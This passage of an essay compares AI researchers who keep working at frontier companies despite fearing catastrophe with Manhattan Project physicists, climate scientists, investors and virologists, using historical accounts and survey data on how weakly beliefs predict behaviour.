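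These are one man's impressions, published forty years later, but they can be compared with the explanations offered for AI researchers' behavior. Fear for one's career is an incentive to stay. Leaving the decision to others looks like diffusion of responsibility, though a physicist could reasonably think that an elected government should decide how to fight a war. Someone who hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan could think it terrible and see no contradiction in building it. He doesn't list inevitability as a reason. By 1945 no other country was close to having a bomb, so nobody could argue that a rival would soon finish one anyway.

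Scientists who had joined to beat Germany should have reconsidered when it surrendered in May 1945. But Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist and the brother of Los Alamos's director, said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Day After Trinity* that "nobody slowed up one little bit". The same documentary describes the laboratory moving to a six-day week shortly after American intelligence learned that the German bomb effort had failed. According to *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002), Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

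Robert Wilson, who was in charge of the laboratory's cyclotron, a particle accelerator, regretted for decades that he had stayed. He had been a pacifist before the war. He said in the documentary that he would like to think he could have walked away when Germany fell, and couldn't understand why he hadn't. His best explanation was that leaving "simply was not in the air". He knew of nobody who had left or suggested it. Rotblat, who had worked on Wilson's own cyclotron, had left less than five months before Germany surrendered. His was the one example that might have led others to consider leaving, but the security officer had made him conceal his reason.

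Wilson called a meeting in early 1945 on the "impact of the gadget", meaning the bomb. He remembered about twenty people coming in one interview and between thirty and fifty in another. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to talk him out of holding it, then came and dominated the discussion. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, Wilson recalls Oppenheimer's argument that governments were about to found the United Nations, and that if they did so without knowing about the bomb, they would plan the peace without considering it and the army might keep it secret afterwards. The group agreed to go back to work and demonstrate the bomb as soon as possible.

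This was a serious argument, but it applied only until delegates signed the United Nations Charter. They signed it on 26 June, before the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July. The physicists had lost a second reason for haste, and again they kept working. By then many of them had a third reason, the war with Japan.

The project's leaders had never relied on the German threat in the same way. In March 1945, according to a memo Byers quotes, Groves agreed with a senior official that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element" but not the need to go ahead. Byers also reports that several historians have found no sign of systematic planning to use the bomb in Europe. As early as May 1943, a committee was discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target. Rotblat's purpose in working on the bomb thus differed from his employers', and he learned this only from a remark at dinner.

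Many researchers at frontier companies also say they are working to beat a less responsible rival. What happened at Los Alamos is some reason to doubt that they would stop if the rival dropped out, even if they sincerely believe they would. An interviewer could ask them now what news about their competitors would make them quit, and ask again if that news arrives. Someone who can't think of any such news probably has other reasons for staying.

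### Dissent without departure

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked out how to produce material for the bomb, objected more openly than those at Los Alamos. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in Los Alamos Science (1983) that the Chicago group had finished its main task some months earlier and could think about moral and political questions. At Los Alamos, Wilson said, people worked day and night and found it hard to stop and think. Scientists at both laboratories knew what the bomb could do, so the difference in workload may explain some of the difference in protest.

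On 11 June 1945 seven members of the Chicago laboratory, led by the German refugee James Franck, sent the government a warning now known as *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons, and proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin by the morning after the bomb's first appearance. They thought other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

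The Franck Report argued that if a nuclear arms race was inevitable, the United States had "all reason to delay its beginning", because it could use the extra time to increase its lead. People at frontier AI companies more often treat an inevitable race as a reason to hurry.

The Franck Report explained that its signers had built the bomb so fast because they feared Germany would have it and use it without scruple. It did not apologise for the bomb or suggest that anyone stop work on it. In old age, one signer, Glenn Seaborg, still defended the decision to build the bomb, saying in the Academy of Achievement's *Glenn Seaborg* that its young critics had not lived through a time when the Allies thought they were losing the race with Hitler.

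Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, advised the government on the proposal. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The government's main committee on the bomb sided with them on 21 June, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Leo Szilard, another signer, then tried a petition. He had helped to start the programme in 1939 by drafting a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. His first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), asked President Truman not to use the bomb in the present phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He rewrote it to attract more support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), allowed for an attack if Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and still refused. This milder version had 70 signatures,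 only eleven more than the first.

Szilard expected some colleagues to say that a protest would achieve nothing. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded them that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not speaking out against the Nazis. Those Germans could also say protest was useless, and protesting would have put their lives and liberty at risk, while American scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

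He may have been too optimistic about the risk. The government's files contain two lists that label the signers "Important" or "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. In a note to the petition, Gene Dannen concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) says that few signers went on working in the weapons industry. Many couldn't get security clearance, and others stayed away for moral reasons.

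The petition hardly reached Los Alamos. Teller considered circulating it there, but later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists knew too little to meddle in politics. Oppenheimer had himself advised the government on using the bomb a few weeks earlier. Teller's account may be unreliable, because the two men became bitter opponents. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the petition but thought the military had already made up its mind. Groves held on to the document until August, and Truman never saw it.

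Meanwhile Compton had asked Farrington Daniels, a senior manager in Chicago, to find out what the staff thought. About two-thirds of the academic staff eligible to vote wrote down the number of the option closest to their view and sealed it in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gives these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
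| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides could cite the poll in their favor. Gizmodo's *Take the Same Ethics Poll* notes that 87% accepted some kind of military use, while only 15% wanted it immediately. However, 83% wanted a demonstration before military use or instead of it. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest, because it could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or over an army base.

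The ballot did not include the option of stopping work, and neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked scientists to stop. The dissenters, like the signers of Pacing the Frontier, addressed their demands to the government rather than to their colleagues. The record is therefore good evidence of what Chicago's scientists thought about bombing Japan, but it can't show how many privately wished they had never started the work.

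### "Technically sweet"

The most quoted explanation of why physicists built the atomic bomb comes from Oppenheimer, who was originally talking about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the bombs dropped on Japan. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against an all-out effort to develop it. The committee had moral objections, and the best design at the time was also unconvincing. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project.

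At a 1954 government hearing on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance, a lawyer pressed him about this change. He replied that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with the result only after they have succeeded. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb, which he didn't think anybody had opposed making.

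Oppenheimer was defending himself against the suspicion that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty, so he had good reason to make his doubts sound technical. His remark is weak evidence of what motivated thousands of other people. But it fits Rotblat's account. Rotblat disliked this attitude, yet he still named curiosity as the most common reason for staying.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, but he no longer does. Like the love of science on Daniel Eth's list of reasons, the line is a motive for doing the work, not a justification for it.

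The second half of Oppenheimer's remark, about arguing afterwards, matters more. Physicists who planned to join the debate after the test succeeded had three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima, and the committee advising the government had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used as soon as possible. Their plan failed even though a tested bomb does nothing until somebody decides to drop it. An AI system that people fear losing control of may be dangerous while its makers are still testing it, as happened on a small scale in the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers who leave the hard questions until after their technical success may then have no time to settle them.

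### The extinction risk that physicists could calculate

The Manhattan Project also faced a risk of human extinction. In 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread until it had burned the whole atmosphere. People also worried that hydrogen in the oceans might fuse.

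Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men thought the danger of a German bomb left them no choice but to continue, and they tried to work out the risk as they went. The physicist Hans Bethe soon found that Teller's reaction could not sustain itself. In an interview published as Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Bethe said he was completely certain of this before the Trinity test and worried that day only that a component he had helped design might fail. *Day After Trinity* recounts that some young technicians were horrified when Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the test would incinerate New Mexico.

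Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report known as LA-602. Burning air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger, so they calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

When the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Even on assumptions that exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses, it never fell below about 1.6, and then only at temperatures above a hundred billion degrees. In the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they conclude that no bomb then under consideration could come close to such temperatures. They say a bomb that might reach them would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that even then another physical effect would provide a further margin of safety.

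In a well-known story, Compton set a limit on the risk he would accept. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. In Nautilus' version, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan gives a figure nine times smaller, slightly less than one in three million, and presents it as the result of a calculation. Horgan later wrote that Compton "allegedly" said it.

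A deeper reason to doubt the number is that nobody could have known it so precisely. Bethe's physics gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the answer was no. A probability of three in a million can therefore only be the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. LA-602 itself ends by calling for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Weapons scientists did make large mistakes. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

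Buck quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". On that view, even competition with a monstrous rival doesn't justify a real chance of extinction. If Compton's limit was three in a million, the pretraining researcher's 10% is about 33,000 times that limit.

She can't do what Bethe did, however, because he was dealing with one proposed mechanism, known laws, and reaction rates that he could estimate or exaggerate to be safe. Nobody has an equation for whether a future AI system will pursue the wrong goals, and the risk also depends on how companies, governments and criminals behave. If Compton really set a limit, he would have taken the lack of a calculation as a reason to take the risk seriously, not to ignore it as some people do, since his rule required the people who wanted to go ahead to show that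 the risk was small enough.

The physicists did not apply that rule to every danger. They also foresaw a nuclear arms race that could kill tens of millions of people, and they went ahead even though they could not calculate how likely it was. An AI catastrophe could be as final as burning the atmosphere, but the evidence for that risk is more like the evidence for an arms race, because both rest on forecasts of how people and new technology will behave. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what scientists do when a calculation gives a 10% chance of extinction, because the physicists never got such a result.

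### How far the comparison holds

AI researchers have fewer excuses for staying than the physicists had. Groves told people so little about one another's work that many employees didn't know they were making a bomb. Researchers at frontier companies know what they are building and have heard the case against it, often from their own chief executive. They can also leave more easily. Rotblat needed permission from military intelligence, and two signers of Szilard's petition were soldiers, who couldn't resign. Since Jacob Coxon resigned, nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI can say that leaving is "not in the air".

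Machine learning researchers are also closer to decisions about how their work is used than most Manhattan Project physicists were. President Truman and his advisers chose whether to drop the bomb, and most physicists had no influence on the choice. At a frontier AI company, the people who train a model work for the people who decide whether to release it, and some senior researchers take part in those decisions. According to Rotblat, most of his colleagues were willing to leave the use of their work to others. That attitude is harder to defend when those others work at the same company.

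The physicists were at war with a regime that was murdering millions of people, and losing to it would have been far worse than losing a market to Google. AI researchers who warn that an authoritarian government could win the race are making a more similar argument, but in peacetime. They do have real rivals, since every frontier company can test its competitors' latest models, whereas the German bomb programme turned out to be almost nothing.

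The clearest difference between the physicists and AI researchers is money. Nobody at Los Alamos had shares in the project, yet people stayed after their main reason for being there had disappeared. Curiosity, momentum, loyalty and fear for their careers can therefore keep people on a project that won't make them rich. This weakens the claim that AI researchers must be staying for their shares. The shares could still influence them, since someone with all the physicists' motives and $44 million of stock has even more reason to stay.

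Rotblat's departure did not visibly delay the bomb, which destroyed Hiroshima less than eight months later. He had been measuring the gamma rays that uranium gives off when it splits, and a large laboratory could manage without him. He kept his promise of silence, so he couldn't influence his colleagues either. The Franck Report and the petition also failed to change how the bomb was used against Japan.

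Their influence came later. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the Franck Report in May 1946, and the Carnegie Endowment (2016) describes it as the founding text of nuclear arms control. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, half a century after leaving Los Alamos. An AI researcher who expects a series of worsening accidents could hope to have a similarly slow influence, but one who agrees with Evan Hubinger that everyone might be dead within ten years can't count on having that much time.

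## Climate scientists and other experts who warn of risk

Climate scientists may be a better guide to how experts behave in ordinary jobs than the physicists at Los Alamos, who were building a secret weapon in wartime. Climate scientists warn the public about a global danger, they can freely change their habits or their jobs, and thousands of them have answered surveys about what they do. If their behaviour also falls well short of their warnings, a similar gap among AI researchers needs no special explanation.

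### Climate researchers who fly

Air travel caused over 90% of researchers' carbon emissions at one institute for atmospheric science, so flying is an obvious test of whether climate researchers act on what they know. For *Use of aviation by climate change researchers*, Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,408 academics in more than fifty countries, with a response rate of about 14%. They compared 219 researchers for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work with about 830 who did not work on either.

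| Behaviour | Climate researchers | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Work flights in a typical year | about 5 | about 4 |
| Buy carbon offsets for work flights at least occasionally | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| Chose another way to travel for work in the past year because of carbon emissions | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| Skipped a work event in the past year because of carbon emissions | 29.2% | 5% |

Climate researchers were almost six times as likely as historians to have stayed away from an event for the climate's sake, although the first row alone makes them look less concerned about the climate. They probably get more invitations and have more reasons to travel, and decline some of them. They also do more fieldwork, but this explains only part of the extra flying. Counting the worried people at AI companies has the same weakness as the first row, because it misses anyone who stays in the job but refuses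 a particular project.

Across the whole sample, researchers who were more worried about climate change flew for work about as often as those who were less worried. Rank and how often a person flew on holiday mattered much more. Climate professors, who presumably know the most about the problem, flew more than anyone else. Samuel Marks similarly wrote that Anthropic's most senior staff are the most concerned about AI. In both fields, the people who best understand the danger may also have the jobs that add most to it.

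Whitmarsh and colleagues then ran an experiment with 362 researchers. Some read about the environmental damage from flying, some read about the unfair effects of climate change on the poor, and the rest read about how to change a car tyre. Both climate texts strengthened people's stated intention to fly less, but nobody checked whether they later did.

The same experiment suggests why a person's estimate of a danger may poorly predict what they plan to do about it. People who felt morally obliged to fly less, or personally responsible for the effects of their work travel, intended much more strongly to cut down. Once Whitmarsh and colleagues allowed for those feelings, awareness of the damage that flying does made no difference to intentions. Survey questions about the probability of an AI catastrophe measure something like awareness. The pretraining researcher could put the risk at 10% without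 feeling responsible for preventing it, and no large survey of AI researchers has included a question about that feeling.

### What worried scientists have changed

Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 scientists from all disciplines, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change* (2024). Of these, 83% were worried about climate change "quite a bit" or "a great deal". In response, 69% said they were driving less, 51% flying less and 39% eating a more plant-based diet.

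These shares are probably too high for scientists in general. UC San Diego's *Climate Crisis Survey Reveals Scientists’ Willingness to Act* explains that the team sent 250,000 emails, so fewer than 4% of the recipients replied, and people who were already active on climate change may have been keener to take part. Comparisons between answers from the same people are more useful. Perrin, Capstick and colleagues (2025), in *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate*, set what the scientists were willing to do beside what they had done:

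| Action | Willing | Have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 58% | 29% |
| Legal protest | 47% | 23% |
| Civil disobedience | 45% | 10% |

About half as many people had taken part in advocacy and legal protest as were willing to. For civil disobedience, which can lead to arrest, the ratio was less than a quarter. Perrin and colleagues, who are activists themselves, think scientists should do more because policymakers may otherwise wonder how serious the problem is. Critics make a similar complaint about AI researchers.

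Dablander's team thinks scientists face two sets of barriers to acting. To become willing to act, they must believe that the action works and stop worrying about their credibility. They then still need time, skills, an opportunity, and a group to join. Vael Gates heard about similar practical barriers from machine learning researchers who were interested in alignment but wanted a specific problem or more knowledge first. This suggests that some people in both fields stay inactive for practical reasons that have little to do with the strength of their beliefs.

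*Actions speak louder than words* (Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry, 2024) quotes the finding that climate researchers in the survey took part in twice as many civic actions on average as scientists from other fields. But *Going Beyond Research* (Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difference was significantly smaller for lifestyle changes such as flying less. Experts may find it easier to campaign than to give things up. They may also have concluded that laws matter more than their own flights, since 91% of all respondents thought that solving the problem requires fundamental changes to social, political and economic systems. Either explanation would also fit AI researchers who sign a statement calling for governments to slow development and then continue their work.

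The most senior climate experts write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2021 the journal *Nature* sent an anonymous survey to 233 of them, and 92 replied. Scientific American's *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (2021) reports that 88% of respondents called global warming a crisis and six in ten expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century. Two-thirds said they engaged in advocacy, though for most of them this included giving speeches or publishing, which is close to their normal work. Just under half had reconsidered major life decisions, such as where to live or whether to have children.

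People who reconsider a decision may not change it. In 2024 *The Guardian* approached 843 senior IPCC authors and asked what they had done. Of the 383 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming, according to Common Dreams, and only 6% thought the world would keep to the agreed limit of 1.5°C, according to Carbon Brief's *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target*. Mother Jones' *Climate Scientists Ponder* (2024) reports that 17 of the 97 women and 7% of the men had chosen to have fewer children or none because of the environmental crisis.

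For these people, belief clearly affected behaviour, since giving up a child is a larger sacrifice than leaving a well-paid job. The evidence is limited, however, because most of the women the newspaper interviewed had decided decades earlier, often because they did not want to add to the world's population, and people can misremember why they made a choice. More than four-fifths of the women and nine-tenths of the men reported no such decision, but it would be wrong to infer that climate scientists who have children secretly think the planet is not at risk.

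*Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024) asked 211 IPCC authors what they expected and what they thought their peers expected. Those with extreme views tended to think the average author's view was closer to their own than it was. Jacob Coxon and Anna Wang may be making the same honest mistake when they describe what their colleagues at AI companies privately believe about AI.

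### Whether audiences mind

*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) tested how the public judges a climate expert who doesn't follow his own advice. Its 3,646 American participants imagined a talk by a leading climate researcher, who tells the audience to use less energy and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asks about his home. In one version he has a modest house with efficient appliances, and in the other a large house with a high energy bill.

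Participants rated his credibility with six statements, which Attari and colleagues combined into a score from −1 to +1. The average was 0.51 for the frugal researcher and 0.07 for the wasteful one. Part of this drop comes from the scale itself, because one of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice. If every participant had switched from strongly agreeing to strongly disagreeing on that statement alone, the average would have fallen by 0.33.

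The effect on policy is more convincing, because participants answered that question first. They supported five of the six policies less when the wasteful researcher recommended them, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. So hypocrisy seems to slightly reduce support for the policies a climate expert recommends.

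In a second experiment, a researcher who had cut his energy use regained most of his credibility, even if he had reformed only partly. Participants judged him by his current behavior. The same could apply to a capabilities researcher who moves to safety work, though the experiments measured only first reactions to an invented person.

Attari and colleagues chose home energy for the main experiment partly because people may excuse flying as something a job requires. It isn't clear whether the public would excuse the pretraining researcher's work for the same reason, since critics object to the job itself. If she advocates a law to slow AI development, her work may make her slightly less persuasive.

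Doing something dramatic may not help either. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an American experiment in which participants read a news article about a climate protest. Whether a scientist took part in the protest made no difference to any of the results. Many participants may have missed that detail, and every version of the article quoted what scientists say about warming.

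All these experiments measure how sincere a person looks to an audience. The audience can be wrong about whether the person is sincere, and in the climate experiments it had only a paragraph to judge from.

### How closely behaviour usually follows belief

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied the gap between what people intend to do and what they do. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that strengthen some people's intentions and then compare their behaviour with that of a control group. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 such experiments. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

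Suppose half of the control group intends to exercise and half exercises. A treatment of average strength would raise the share who intend to exercise to about 75%, but the share who exercise to only about 64%. Few people would accuse those who intend to exercise but don't of lying about their intentions.

Believing that AI is risky is further from action than intending to act is. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely must still conclude that she should leave her job, form an intention to leave, and then leave, and she can stop at any point. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews several hundred studies that measured people's views first and their behaviour later. Intentions had a correlation of 0.42 with behaviour, while attitudes, meaning how good or bad people thought it would be to do something, had a correlation of 0.30. With a correlation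 of 0.30, about 60% of people whose attitude is more favourable than average also do more than average, compared with 50% by chance.

Conner and Norman also report that whether people find an activity pleasant or interesting predicts their behaviour better than whether they think it is useful or harmful. If the same is true of careers, a researcher who finds pretraining both absorbing and dangerous will usually carry on with it. However, much of this research is about habits such as diet and exercise, and a career is a much bigger decision. People may think harder about a big decision, which should make their choice more consistent with their beliefs, but they also have more to lose.

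Even when money gives people a strong reason to act on their beliefs, the link between belief and action is weak. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) matched wealthy investors' survey answers with their account holdings. Investors who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares.

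Take two investors who expect returns of 5% and 15%. If the first has 60% of her money in shares, the second will typically have about 67%. A standard textbook formula for how much to invest is

share of portfolio = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

where γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk and σ is how much share prices vary. With γ at 4 and σ at 20%, the two investors should differ by 0.10 / (4 × 0.04), or about 62 percentage points. They actually differ by seven. That is what weak sensitivity means: beliefs push behaviour in the expected direction, but only about a ninth as far as the formula implies.

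The investors who thought a stock market disaster more likely also expected lower returns, and investors generally kept much the same outlook from one survey to the next. Changes in belief only weakly predicted when someone would trade, but people who did trade tended to buy if they had become more optimistic and sell if they had become less so. The link between beliefs and holdings was stronger among investors who paid attention and felt confident in their forecasts.

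This suggests that which jobs AI researchers move to is a better test than who quits. Most people rarely change jobs, often for reasons such as a partner's move or a bad manager. Among researchers who are changing jobs anyway, those who give higher estimates of the risk should choose safety work more often. If they don't, that would be fairly strong evidence that their estimates have no effect on their careers.

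### Who the climate scientists resemble

These figures make the gap between AI researchers' beliefs and behaviour look ordinary, but the comparison fits some researchers much better than others. A climate scientist who flies to a conference adds a little to a problem that the rest of her job helps to solve, and her closest counterpart in AI is a safety researcher at a frontier company. The Bayesian programmer is more like a worried biologist who keeps doing biology. Surveys have found many such biologists, which shows that the programmer's choice is normal.

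A climate scientist could take the train instead of flying and keep the same job, but a pretraining researcher can't remove the dangerous part of her work, because her job is to make models more capable.

An AI researcher's contribution may also be far larger than a climate scientist's. If a climate scientist takes five flights a year and each adds a tonne of carbon dioxide, she adds about one part in eight billion of the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit each year. In the earlier illustration, one AI researcher had a 1 in 20,000 share in causing a catastrophe, which is 400,000 times larger. Even if that share were a hundred times too high, the climate scientist could still say with much more justification that her own behaviour hardly matters. But she would give up far less by skipping a conference than an AI researcher would by resigning.

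The best counterpart to the pretraining researcher would be a petroleum geologist who thinks climate change is a catastrophe and keeps looking for oil. Such people surely exist, but some evidence suggests they are less common than one might expect. In *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, Doran and Zimmerman (2009) surveyed about 3,000 earth scientists on whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 97% said yes, compared with 47% of economic geologists, who study deposits of useful materials such as ores and fuels.

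The survey is old and included only about a hundred economic geologists, many of whom would have worked on metals rather than oil. Still, it fits a familiar pattern in which people whose industry does damage tend to doubt the damage. This may be because doubters choose those careers or because the careers lead people to doubt. Either way, most of them don't believe their industry does the damage, so their work doesn't conflict with their beliefs.

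The best-known staff of AI companies have not dismissed the danger, although they could have joined respected scientists such as Yann LeCun in doing so. This is some evidence that their concern is sincere, but colleagues who have not spoken publicly may be more like the geologists and dismiss the danger.

Virologists who make dangerous viruses spread more easily are another close parallel, because their experiments create the hazard that critics fear. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to do this in nature, so that governments could prepare. Other scientists thought a laboratory accident might start the pandemic that the research was supposed to help prevent.

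In January 2012 both leaders and 37 other flu researchers agreed to stop these experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year and ended after several governments had reviewed their rules. So researchers whose own work was allegedly dangerous stopped together for a time. As with the pause on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, the field was small, and nobody stood to lose a lot of money by waiting.

The virologists don't seem to have had a contribution gap, however. Those who did the experiments generally argued that good laboratories kept the risk low and that the benefits justified it. Most of the alarm came from other people. Nobody appears to have surveyed the virologists on the probability of a catastrophe, so their private fears are unknown. At frontier AI companies, some of the people who do the work also give the alarming estimates. None of these other professions has a well-documented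 example of this on a similar scale.

### What staying in the job can prove

Critics who call AI researchers insincere treat the failure to act as evidence of disbelief. The data on climate researchers give a rough idea of how strong that evidence is. Suppose an academic is equally likely to come from either of the groups that Whitmarsh and colleagues compared, and all we know about him beyond that is whether he skipped a work event last year because of its carbon emissions.

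| What he did | Chance that he is a climate researcher |
|---|---|
| Nothing known | 50% |
| Did not skip an event | 43% |
| Skipped an event | 85% |

Climate researchers are an imperfect proxy for people who take climate change seriously, because many historians take it seriously too. But the table shows why action is more informative than inaction. Few people skip an event for the climate's sake unless they care a lot, so skipping one is evidence that a person cares. Most people who care a lot still attend events, so attending is very little evidence that a person doesn't care.

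The same is probably true of resignations from AI companies. Coxon's departure is stronger evidence of his beliefs than staying is of his colleagues' beliefs, because most people who sincerely believe in the risk would stay too. Refusing to do something easy, such as signing a petition, would be stronger evidence of disbelief than staying.

An ordinary gap between belief and action is therefore a good defence against the charge of lying, but it doesn't justify the work. If the pretraining researcher really believes her 10% estimate, she needs a better justification than that other people also fail to act on their beliefs.
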